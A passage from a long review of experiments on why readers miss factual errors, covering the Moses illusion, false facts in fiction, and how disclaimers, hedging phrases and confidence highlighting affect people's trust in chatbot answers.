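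However, people still miss many errors when the instructions are clear. The researchers used the same option in an online experiment with 200 people in the United States, who were told that "some of these questions are impossible to answer". Participants accepted 53% of the distorted questions. Excluding questions whose key fact a participant could not supply afterwards hardly changed the result. Their false-alarm rate was only 2%, so they could have been much more suspicious than they were.

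### A second chance to answer

Thinking again might help where a warning and a reward do not. In the first experiment of *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys gave 100 Americans a warning with an example: nobody can name Barack Obama's oldest son, because he has only daughters. Each person then gave two answers to each of 20 questions, ten of which were distorted. They had five seconds for the first answer, while also having to remember a pattern of crosses. They had unlimited time for the second and were told to reflect.

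Participants correctly rejected 20% of the distorted questions the first time and 36% the second time. Accuracy on the sound questions also rose, from 89% to 92%, so general suspicion does not explain the gain. Participants answered 63% of the distorted questions wrongly both times, corrected themselves on 17%, and were right both times on 19%.

Reconsidering may also have only made up for the time pressure and memory task that hampered people's first answers. The researchers gave the same questions to a separate group of 50 people, who answered once, at their own pace, with nothing to memorise. This group got 64% of all the questions right, sound and distorted together, compared with 65% for the final answers of the people who answered twice. This suggests that people gain little from reconsidering an answer they did not have to rush.

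### Whether readers half-notice the error

A warning could still work if readers half-notice the errors they miss and need only a reason to act on their doubt. Reder and Kusbit found that people slowed down at names they went on to accept. Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) found that people took longer to accept a distorted statement than to reject it, although the researchers suspected that their procedure had caused this. These delays may not show that readers noticed anything, because people also read slowly when they are unsure of a subject, and unsure readers miss more errors.

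Eye-tracking is a more natural test because people can read whole passages at their usual pace. Bohan and Sanford (2008) used it to study hard-to-detect errors and found no reliable disturbance in people's eye movements when they missed an error. If that holds generally, missed errors of this kind produce no weak signal that a warning could amplify.

*Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* reports contrary evidence. In all three experiments, people who fell for the illusion were less confident in their answers than people who correctly answered questions without an error, even under time pressure. The researchers did not test each participant's knowledge, so some of the lower confidence could come from people who did not know the facts. But the difference in confidence tended to depend on how closely the wrong word resembled the right one, which is harder to explain by ignorance alone.

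The two findings may be compatible. People who have been warned and must rate their confidence after each answer have more reason to feel uneasy than people reading a passage. But the people in Beucler's experiments were warned and could reject the question, and most still chose the tempting answer, so any doubt they felt was usually too weak to change their response.

### How much of the illusion remains

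The table compares conditions within each study. Participants in the Kamas and Speckmann experiments all knew that some questions might be faulty, so those rows show what each measure added to a warning.

| Change | Source | Errors missed, without and with the change | False alarms, without and with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name in the focus of the sentence | Brédart and Modolo | 34% and 9% | Not available |
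| Wrong name in underlined capitals | Brédart and Docquier | 32% and 14% | Not available |
| Instructions that put accuracy first | Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans | 33% and 18% | Not available |
| Watching for errors without answering | Kamas and colleagues | 37% and 38% | 5% and 11% |
| Critical word in capitals, first experiment | Kamas and colleagues | 36% and 23% | 4% and 9% |
| Critical word in capitals, repeat | Kamas and colleagues | 32% and 27% | 4% and 6% |
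| Earlier question about a distinguishing fact | Kamas and colleagues | 42% and 30% | 4% and 3% |
| Gain or loss of 30 cents per answer | Speckmann and Unkelbach | 45% and 39% | 11% and 11% |

The three largest proportional reductions in missed errors come from experiments without usable false-alarm rates. Where researchers counted false alarms, people still missed 23% to 39% of the errors after the warning or instruction. People told directly to find errors therefore still miss a substantial share of them, at least when the wrong term closely resembles the right one.

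Kamas and colleagues attribute this persistence to the level at which the matching happens. In their hypothetical example, the word "Moses" supplies a sixth of the activation that a question sends to the stored story of the ark, and emphasis raises this to a quarter. The increase spreads over everything a person associates with Moses, including both the features he shares with Noah and the facts that do not fit the ark. The balance between matching and clashing features stays the same, so the name is no easier to reject. General vigilance should fail for the same reason if it only directs more attention to each word.

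Asking people first about the sea that Moses parted was the only change in these experiments that improved their sensitivity to errors without making them more suspicious. The rise in d', from about 2.45 to 2.95, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. But whoever wrote that question already knew that the name was wrong. A reader could perhaps copy the method by asking what else they know about each important person named in a text, though this would be slow and none of these experiments tested it.

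Whether readers notice an error can depend more on how well it fits its setting than on any instruction. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people, in a questionnaire on social issues, where the survivors of a crash should be buried. When the crash involved a plane, 26% to 46% of people noticed that survivors do not need burying, depending on how the question was worded. When it involved a bicycle, 73% to 93% noticed. Burial fits what people expect after a plane crash, so they seem to have examined the word "survivors" less closely.

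Büttner compares the illusion to functional fixedness, the difficulty people have in seeing a new use for a familiar object. On this view, readers handle a question in their usual way even when it needs different treatment. In ratings she collected, the sentences that researchers use to produce the illusion also differed from ordinary sentences in several respects. Miss rates from trivia questions may therefore be a poor guide to longer texts, in which readers are following a story or an argument rather than working through a list of questions.

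## Experiments with slowed reading and marked errors in stories

People reading a story have no question to answer and seldom expect mistakes. Elizabeth Marsh, a psychologist at Duke University, and her colleagues put false facts in short stories to see what these readers learn. They tested two remedies, giving readers more time and showing them which claims to check, and both led readers to repeat more of the errors. Tasks that make readers decide whether each claim is true have worked much better.

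### How the story method works

In *Learning facts from fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people short stories that mentioned real-world facts and, after a short delay, a general-knowledge test. In such experiments, a story can state a fact correctly, state it wrongly or leave it out. Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, give the example of a story that names St Petersburg as the capital of Russia. The test later asks for the capital. Researchers compare how often people answer "St Petersburg" after reading the error and after reading a story that doesn't mention the capital. The difference measures suggestibility, the tendency to answer a factual question with a false claim from a story.

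Correct facts in a story raise the number of right answers on the test, and false ones raise the number of wrong answers, even when the truth is well known. Some people in the 2003 experiments also said they had known the false answer before they read the story, although they were unlikely to have come across it anywhere else.

The Moses experiments measure whether people notice an error as they read, whereas the story experiments measure how the error affects them later. The later effects are closer to the harm that matters outside the laboratory, because a reader who misses a mistake and then forgets it suffers little harm. People can also read the stories normally, since the researchers need not mention errors until the experiment is over.

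However, the number of errors that people repeat is a poor measure of how many they missed. A reader can notice an error and still repeat it, or miss it and still answer correctly from older knowledge. People who repeat a claim may not believe it either, because some may assume that the test is about the stories. As with the trivia questions, researchers have to use well-known facts, or test each person's knowledge, to be sure that readers could have caught the errors. In one experiment that Rapp and colleagues cite, retrieving the correct facts a week before reading the stories did not protect people from the errors.

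Fiction may also invite less scrutiny than other texts, since readers expect novelists to invent things. Some evidence suggests that the findings apply more widely. Rapp and colleagues list experiments in which people learned false information from films and factual texts. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, gave 1,742 people a short story labelled as either true or invented, and the label made no difference to how they read it. In other work from Rapp's laboratory, however, readers relied less on false claims in science fiction and fantasy than in stories with ordinary settings.

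### Slower presentation

In 2008, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh presented stories containing errors at different speeds and counted how many of the errors people later gave as answers. People repeated more of them after the slower presentation. Fazio and Marsh had expected slower presentation to reduce suggestibility, because in earlier research on false memories, people often made fewer errors when the material came slowly enough for them to monitor it.

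The researchers also asked some readers to mark whether each sentence contained an error, and this did reduce suggestibility. They concluded that readers passively accept what they read in a story and need a constant reminder to check it. In a study by Marsh, Meade and Roediger, reading a story more than once, which also gives people more time with each claim, did not protect participants either.

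Research on eyewitnesses suggests the opposite. In these experiments, people watch an event, read a description of it that contains wrong details, and then answer questions about what they saw. In an earlier study, people warned just before reading the description read it more slowly and remembered the event more accurately. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, tested whether slow reading would help without a warning. Naturally slow readers noticed more of the discrepancies. People told to read slowly also noticed more than people told to read quickly, and were less misled by the wrong details.

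The tasks differ in at least two ways that could explain the conflict. First, an eyewitness compares the description with a single event they have just watched, while a story reader would have to recall something learned years ago without any prompt from the plot. Second, people told to read slowly control their own pace and decide how to use the extra time, while people shown the text slowly may just wait for the next sentence. No experiment described here varied these two factors separately.

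If readers miss errors because they lack time, hurrying them should also make their judgments worse. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann tested this in *Judging fast and slow* using the truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more readily after encountering it before. They expected time pressure to make people rely more on how easy a statement felt and less on what they knew. In three experiments, time pressure did not increase the effect.

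### Phrases in red

Readers might fail to check a story because they cannot tell which statements are claims about the real world. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, printed in red some of the phrases that needed checking, so readers only had to judge whether those phrases were right. The stories contained both correct and misleading information, some of it familiar and some obscure.

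Readers repeated the errors more often when the text marked them in red, even errors that contradicted well-known facts. Eslick and colleagues concluded that people pick up errors because they fail to monitor what they read. Readers apparently have less trouble finding the claims that need monitoring than monitoring them.

The red print did not mean that a phrase was false, so Rapp and colleagues overstate its meaning when they write at one point that "false information is clearly identified for participants". A reader who sees a mark meaning "check this" still has to decide whether the phrase is wrong, which a mark meaning "this is wrong" would make unnecessary.

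Even a mark that identifies a statement as false can fail. Marsh and Yang (2017) describe an experiment by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone in which red print meant that a statement was false. Readers whom the experimenters interrupted still acted afterwards as if the false statements were true. Readers apparently need some spare attention to use even a clear label.

### How attention can strengthen an error

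Rapp and colleagues offer the same explanation for the effects of slow presentation and red print. Reading that the capital of Russia is St Petersburg leaves a memory of the claim, separate from the older knowledge that the capital is Moscow. More time or attention makes the new memory stronger. A test question about the capital brings back both memories, and the recent one may come to mind first. The reader then gives the story's answer, perhaps without recalling where it came from.

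Checking the claim while reading can change this in two ways. The new memory may include the judgment that the story was wrong, or recalling "Moscow" may make that answer easier to recall later. Rapp and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate these possibilities, and both may be true. In either case, the reader has to recall the correct fact while reading.

Readers often don't check a statement against what they know. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who later showed that they knew the facts. The researchers called this knowledge neglect and proposed that people sometimes judge a statement by how easily it reads, even when they could have relied on what they know.

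*Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that account. Its two experiments, with 324 participants, support a model in which people consult their knowledge first. If retrieved knowledge takes priority, a task meant to reduce missed errors only has to make people retrieve what they know. If ease of reading can override even available knowledge, the task also has to make people act on that knowledge.

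### Making readers decide

Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, compared several remedies using the same kind of stories. In their first experiment, warnings about errors did not reduce reliance on the stories. According to Eslick and colleagues, warned readers became more cautious overall but not more selective, the same shift in response bias seen in the question-answering studies. In the second experiment, everyone received a warning, and some people read simpler versions written for pupils of about 11 or 12 instead of 17 or 18. Suggestibility did not fall, even though simpler prose should have left readers more attention for checking.

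Readers later repeated fewer of the stories' errors only in the third experiment, in which they pressed a key when they detected an error, though they still repeated some. Dreyer (2013), who summarised the study for the website OnFiction, describes the procedure as a prompt after every sentence. She adds that readers repeated about 5% of the errors they had acknowledged while reading.

Rapp and colleagues asked readers of a 19-page story about a kidnapping to do more than press a key. The characters discuss 16 everyday topics, such as whether seat belts save lives, and each reader saw half of the claims in a true form and half in a false one. Beforehand, a separate group of 30 students chose the more accurate version of each claim, and on average 92% chose correctly. After the story, the readers spent seven and a half minutes on puzzles, then judged 16 statements about the same topics, mixed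 with unrelated ones. The researchers told them to go by what is true in everyday life.

In the first experiment, 28 students simply read the story. They misjudged 29.4% of the statements when the story had given the false version and 14.5% when it had given the true one. Another 28 students, who read an unrelated detective story, also misjudged 14.5%. The false claims had therefore increased errors, while the students had learned nothing new from the true ones.

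The researchers then gave 28 new students a pencil and asked them to correct any facts they thought were wrong. The gap between false and true versions shrank from 14.9 percentage points to 4.4. Because this comparison was between separate experiments and was statistically fragile, they repeated it with 96 students randomly assigned to read, highlight errors or correct them. They also removed the characters' arguments for the claims and rewrote some of the test statements. The students who only read still got 19.5% of statements wrong after false claims, compared with 9.4% after true ones (a difference of 0.65 standard deviations). The other two groups did no worse after false claims than after true ones.

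The table shows their judgements on topics where the story had given the false version. The test included both true and false statements, so d' can be calculated from the group averages.

| Task while reading | Average reading time | True statements called false | False statements called true | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 19 min 41 s | 22.7% | 16.4% | 1.73 |
| Highlighting errors | 22 min 53 s | 16.4% | 8.6% | 2.34 |
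| Correcting errors | 24 min 8 s | 10.2% | 7.0% | 2.75 |

Both kinds of mistake became rarer, so the students had not just become more willing to call everything false. Students who only read the story had a d' of about 2.66 on topics it described accurately, so correcting the text seems to have removed most or all of the harm from the errors. Each percentage in the table is based on about 128 judgements, too few to show whether correcting works better than highlighting. The overall benefit of the two tasks was statistically reliable across readers but fell slightly short of the usual threshold across topics.

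Students who corrected or highlighted the story showed little sign of becoming more doubtful of true claims. After true claims, students got 9.4% of the statements wrong if they had only read the story, 10.2% if they had corrected it and 12.5% if they had highlighted it. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but the experiment had too few students to rule out a modest rise in suspicion.

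The marks also provide a measure of detection, which most story experiments lack. In the last experiment, students who highlighted or corrected errors marked an average of 5.3 of the eight false claims and about 0.7 of the eight true ones, though some of the marks on true claims may have been corrections of style or grammar. They missed about a third of the false claims, much like people who look for distorted trivia questions, even though nearly everyone in the earlier survey knew the truth. In the earlier pencil experiment, students made an average of 17 changes to a story but caught only about half of its eight false claims.

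The benefit was mostly limited to the errors students caught. When they had corrected a false claim, they later got 4% of the statements about that topic wrong, compared with 27% when they had missed it. For highlighting, the figures were 2% and 23%. In the pencil experiment, the figures were 11% and 26%, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations, which rises to 0.83 if only written corrections count. Rapp and colleagues note that people who missed an error were as likely to rely on it as people who had only read the story.

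Part of this difference must reflect prior knowledge, because people catch errors on subjects they know well and would do better on those subjects anyway. The random assignment provides stronger evidence that the tasks helped. The errors that students missed were also presumably harder, so if they did no worse than ordinary readers on these, looking carefully could have helped a little. A generally critical attitude may still have some value, but the comparison of caught and missed errors suggests that most of the gain came from judging particular claims.

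Extra time does not seem to explain the gain. Correcting took about four and a half minutes longer than reading alone, an increase of 23%, and highlighting took about three minutes longer. The effect of the tasks remained when the researchers adjusted for reading time. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that held time equal, because the tasks themselves caused the delay, but the result fits the finding that slower presentation did harm.

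### When the reader does not know

Rapp and colleagues chose claims that most students could reject from memory, so their results say little about facts that readers never knew.

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) studied the role of knowledge in the truth effect, in which repetition makes statements seem truer. When participants first saw the statements, some rated how true they were and others rated how interesting they were. Rating truth first prevented the effect for false statements, but only when participants had the relevant knowledge.

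Readers who lack the knowledge to judge a claim can look it up, and Donovan and Rapp (2020) found that searching online reduced the harm done by inaccurate text. Searching gives readers a fact to compare with the claim, but they have to leave the text and trust the source they find. They also have to decide that the claim is worth looking up, and they are least likely to do so when an error raises no doubt.

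Errors in news headlines are harder to catch because readers often don't know a specific fact that contradicts them. In an online experiment, Fazio (2020) asked some people to explain how they knew a headline was true or false before they said whether they would share it. Compared with people who gave no explanation, they were less willing to share false headlines but about as willing to share true ones. The benefit was smaller for headlines they had seen earlier in the experiment. The task may have helped because people can reject some headlines as implausible without knowing the facts. But Fazio measured what people said they would share, and someone may decline to share a story they still believe.

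How long the protection lasts is also unclear. The students in Rapp's experiments took the test within minutes of finishing the story, when they could probably still remember what they had crossed out. Appel and Richter (2007) found that false statements in a story became more persuasive over two weeks. If readers remember a claim longer than they remember judging it false, a correction that works after seven minutes may be much less effective after two weeks.

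### Slowing a reader and making a reader evaluate

The results suggest distinguishing remedies that only give readers more time with a claim, or draw their attention to it, from remedies that make them decide whether it is true. The table applies this distinction to the main experiments.

| Study | What readers did | Verdict on each claim | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazio and Marsh, 2008 | Followed a slower presentation | No | More errors repeated |
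| Fazio and Marsh, 2008 | Marked whether each sentence had an error | Yes | Fewer errors repeated |
| Marsh and Fazio, 2006 | Read after a warning | No | No reduction |
| Marsh and Fazio, 2006 | Pressed a key for errors | Yes | Fewer errors repeated |
| Eslick and colleagues | Read phrases in red that needed checking | Requested | More errors repeated |
| Tousignant and colleagues | Read slowly on instruction | No | More discrepancies noticed |
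| Rapp and colleagues | Highlighted or corrected errors | Yes | Fewer wrong judgements |
| Brashier and colleagues | Rated truth at first sight | Yes | No truth effect if they knew the facts |
| Fazio, 2020 | Explained why a headline was true or false | Yes | Less willing to share false headlines |

The red phrases fit the distinction awkwardly, because the researchers did ask readers to evaluate them. Eslick and colleagues infer that readers did not do so. That defence of the distinction would be circular if the repeated errors were the only evidence for the distinction. The marks in Rapp's experiments are separate evidence, because they show which claims each reader had rejected, and those were the claims that did little harm later.

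Rapp's highlighters and Eslick's readers both saw coloured phrases on the page, but the highlighters had chosen the phrases themselves. The opposite results may be due to that choice or to other differences between the studies. Eslick's readers answered general-knowledge questions, some about obscure facts, while Rapp's judged statements about familiar everyday matters. An experiment that gave the same story to both kinds of reader would be a much better test of whether the choice matters.

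The eyewitness results are the clearest exception, because slow reading helped even though no one asked readers to judge whether the text was accurate. Perhaps people who have just watched an event compare it with the description unprompted, and reading slowly gives them time to finish. If so, slower reading could help people catch errors in the minutes of a meeting they have just left, but not in an article that misstates something they learned at school.

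## Experiments with warnings and confidence marks on AI answers

People reading a story can compare it with what they already know, but people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. A remedy for missed errors in AI text therefore has to make people check the answers as well as read them closely. Designers have tried general notices that any answer may be wrong, and marks showing how confident the system is in a particular answer or phrase. In the main experiment on general notices, adding one slightly improved people's judgement. Marks have had mixed results, and in one study they led people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

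### A notice on every answer

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a notice modelled on the one ChatGPT carried in September 2023: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." They had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answer 54 general questions in three versions: correct, slightly false and grossly false. For example, where the correct colour was white, the slightly false version gave pale violet, and the grossly false version gave neon green, with the added claim that space agencies were keeping it secret.

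Each of the 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of the participants saw the notice with every answer. The researchers counted a false answer as detected if the participant rated it 1 or 2.

| Kind of answer | Average rating without notice | Average rating with notice | Detected without notice | Detected with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
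| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Grossly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The notice lowered ratings of false answers but did not change ratings of correct ones. The gap between correct and slightly false answers grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points, and the gap between correct and grossly false answers grew from 1.42 to 1.70. This looks like better judgement, whereas warned readers in the story experiments became more cautious about everything.

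But the improvement was small. Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation in ratings a factor explains after allowing for the other factors. It was .01 for the difference between the notice's effects on true and false answers, compared with .59 for whether the answer was correct, slightly false or grossly false. Even with the notice displayed, people failed to reject about two-thirds of the slightly false answers, though they rated some of these "unsure" rather than believing them.

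The result is hard to generalize to ordinary chatbot use. Two-thirds of the answers were false, and the false ones often had a sensational tone that could give them away. Both groups had to rate accuracy, so even the people who saw no notice had a reason to evaluate each claim. People without such a reason might benefit more from the notice, or they might ignore it. Participants saw the notice for only about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether they would stop noticing it.

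Nahar and colleagues chose not to ask participants whether they knew the relevant facts, because the question could have put both groups on guard. It is therefore impossible to say how many misses were semantic illusions and how many came from not knowing them.

Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer before they rated it. Those who saw the notice disliked 31% of the answers, compared with 27% among those who didn't, but both groups liked and shared about as many. The researchers cite earlier findings that people share things for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If so, a notice could improve what people believe without doing much to stop errors spreading.

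Metzger and colleagues (2024) compared disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations with an authoritative style of writing. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) report in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that the disclaimers reduced excessive trust. Readers who trust a chatbot less do not necessarily catch more of its errors.

### Doubt in the wording of an answer

Unlike a notice on every answer, a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" can show readers which answers to check, at least if it appears where the errors are. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested such phrases on 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and attributed to a fictional search engine. These participants could also follow links or search the web. Half of the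 AI's answers were wrong.

For two of the groups, half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems").

| | AI without doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
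| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

First-person doubt reduced agreement by six points and raised accuracy by nine. Changes of these sizes could occur together only if people rejected more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attributed the gain in accuracy to less overreliance, meaning less acceptance of wrong AI answers. Impersonal doubt had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The difference in accuracy between the two wordings could also have been due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the first person works better.

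The researchers had added the phrases expressing doubt to answers at random, so their presence did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. People in the first-person group were right about 76% of the time when the answer expressed doubt and 74% when it did not. Both figures are well above the 64% for people who saw no expressions of doubt, although they come from separate statistical models and are only roughly comparable. The phrases seem to have worked as a general warning that made people more careful even with answers that sounded sure.

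However, people who saw first-person doubt were less inclined to use the system, and one complained that it was too non-committal to trust. A company that wants to keep its users has a reason to prefer the impersonal wording, which did not put people off in this way but did not reliably improve accuracy. The people without AI did at least as well as any other group, in less time. The first-person phrases recovered most of the accuracy that people had lost by consulting the AI. The comparison with people who had no AI is harsh on the system because the researchers chose questions on which it was wrong half the time.

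Small changes in wording can have much larger effects on reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested several dozen phrases for introducing an answer. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

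These effects look much larger than the six-point drop in Kim's experiment, but that drop was in agreement with the AI, and people can agree with an answer without relying on it. Someone who distrusts an answer may look it up and find that it was right. In Kim's experiment, people who never saw the AI's answers still gave the same ones 58% of the time.

### One confidence label for a whole answer

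Designers can also put a label under an answer without changing its wording. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot conversation about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either correct or wrong. The wrong drug answer, for instance, gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Most participants saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer. Others saw only source icons or nothing extra.

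On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. Correct and wrong answers also received average ratings of 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The confidence label therefore affected belief in an answer about as much as whether the answer was correct, and both effects were small. Warren and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on whether the answer was correct, so a high-confidence label would make a wrong answer more believable and a low-confidence label would make a correct answer less believable.

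Participants could not follow links or look anything up, so the experiment measured first impressions rather than what people do with a label when they can act on it. It does show that a label's usefulness depends on its accuracy, because participants did not recognize inaccurate labels.

Users also disagreed about what the labels meant. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and some as the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to. If many users read labels that way, a high-confidence label discourages the checking that would show when the label is wrong.

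### How software estimates confidence

The researchers in these experiments chose which answers to mark as uncertain. A real product has to estimate confidence automatically, and most methods start from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the model's own confidence rating, or the agreement among repeated answers to the same question.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and many systems can record the probability of the one it chose. To mark words, software has to combine the pieces. Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities and calculated

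uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

Suppose a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The average log probability is about −0.34, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71, so the word gets an uncertainty of 0.29. The software colours it a faint red, and would colour a word with an uncertainty of 0.8 much darker.

This method takes little extra computation because the model already produces the numbers, but they depend on word choice as much as on the facts. A model that could have written "scientist" may give "physicist" a low probability even when both are true. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", where the date should be 1903. In this example, marking single words puts a moderate warning on "physicist", although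 the word is correct, and scoring the whole sentence gives 0.52, which is almost useless to a reader. Scores for meaningful phrases are much more useful: 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for the wrong date, "1901".

Averaging over a long answer causes a similar loss. If 49 words each have a probability of 0.95 and a wrong year has a probability of 0.2, the average is still 0.935. Using only the least probable token avoids this but also flags rare names and oddly divided words. As a compromise, *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging the probabilities of each pair of neighbouring words and keeping the lowest average. In the same example, a pair containing the wrong year scores 0.575, while the other pairs score 0.95.

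Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four question sets with four fairly small models. Given one wrong and one right answer, it rated the wrong one as riskier between 67% and 89% of the time, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Marks based on these ratings would be informative, but they would also flag many correct answers and miss many wrong ones.

Asking the model to state its confidence is simpler still, because it requires no access to probabilities. The model can also give a separate figure for each step in its reasoning. However, models tend to overstate their confidence, including when they are wrong.

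The remaining method has the model answer the same question many times and checks how often the other answers support each claim. If the date of Curie's prize changes from one answer to the next, the model probably has no firm basis for it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as a single answer, so they trained a small add-on to predict the result from the model's internal activity while it writes one answer. The add-on was very good at distinguishing claims that the repeated answers supported from claims that they didn't, but the labels it learned from came from those answers rather than from an encyclopaedia.

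### Errors the model makes confidently

All three methods measure properties of the model, not the truth of its answers. If a model has learned a false claim firmly, the wrong words will have high probabilities, its stated confidence will be high, and its repeated answers will agree. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between repeated answers shows that an answer is stable, and that a stable answer can be false.

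The blind spot matters because readers are liable to share it. A model could firmly learn a mistake that often appears in ordinary writing, and a reader could believe it too. Readers also tend to pass over a mistake that fits its setting well, like Moses on the ark. Nobody in these experiments measured how often highlighters and readers miss the same errors, but a highlighter that missed mainly the errors readers also miss would add much less protection than its overall accuracy suggests.

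Software can avoid the problem by checking each claim against an outside source. The marks then show whether a source supports the claim, which is closer to what most people would take a mark to mean. This takes more time, and it works only if a suitable source exists and the software finds it.

### Marks on words, reasoning steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues used real confidence estimates and compared finer and coarser marks. Their 192 participants, nearly all with a university degree and none in a medical job, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or use a Google search panel beside it.

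One group of 48 saw no marks. A second group saw a bar with the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own stated uncertainty. The fourth saw each word shaded red according to its probability, and could set how uncertain a word had to be before the shading appeared. All groups saw the same answer text.

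The table gives the figures from the running text of the paper, with d' calculated from the group averages.

| Marks | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Right answers overall | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 0.90 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 0.60 |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 0.87 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 1.02 |

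None of the marks improved accuracy, and the differences between the groups were within chance. Marks on words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so participants became more inclined to accept the AI's answers but not reliably better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word marks reassure people. Most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so most of the text stays pale, and a reader may take the absence of red to mean that somebody has checked the text. Some participants used the red words to decide what to verify, while others found them distracting.

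People who saw marks on reasoning steps opened a link on 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no marks. They also searched the web less (24.7% against 34.2%), reported relying more on the AI, and were less confident in their final answers. The researchers think that people treated the diagram of reasoning steps as a substitute for looking things up.

A more favourable reading is that the diagram helped people skip checks they did not need. People who saw it checked more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, a difference that was not reliable in the group without marks. They were also about as accurate as that group, despite checking less. However, they did not finish reliably faster, so they apparently spent any time they saved on links looking at the diagram.

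Some of the paper's figures conflict. In the text, people without marks agreed with 51.7% of the wrong answers, but a table gives 47.2%. The text's figure fits better with the reported overall agreement of 67.4%, because half the answers were wrong and the table's figures would average only 64.6%. Word marks look more harmful by the table's figures, where they raised agreement with wrong answers by about 11 points, than by the text's, where the rise was about six. By the text's figures, d' was slightly higher with word marks than without marks (1.02 against 0.90), but by the table's it was about the same (0.97 against 0.99).

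The figures for link clicks are less consistent. The text gives the rate for people who saw the diagram as 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which cannot average close to 31.8%. The drop in clicks is probably real, since the self-reports and web searches are consistent with it, but its size is uncertain.

### Marks that helped people work

Highlighting has had better results in other experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2025) studied programmers who used AI to complete code. According to Warren and colleagues, highlighting the parts that a programmer was likely to edit helped them finish faster, and they preferred it. The paper's title, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, refers to the word-probability method. Kim and colleagues cite the paper to support their point that such probabilities may not match what users mean by uncertainty.

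Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) tested highlights on uncertain parts of AI answers in a search tool. Kim and colleagues think the results of both studies support showing uncertainty to users, especially when the estimates are well calibrated. Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims marked as 80% certain are true.

Do and colleagues (2025) coloured parts of AI answers by how factual they were likely to be. Warren and colleagues report that, compared with plain text, this made the answers easier to validate and increased people's trust in them. Higher trust is an improvement only if the answers are accurate. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more of the AI's correct answers, the familiar problem of false alarms.

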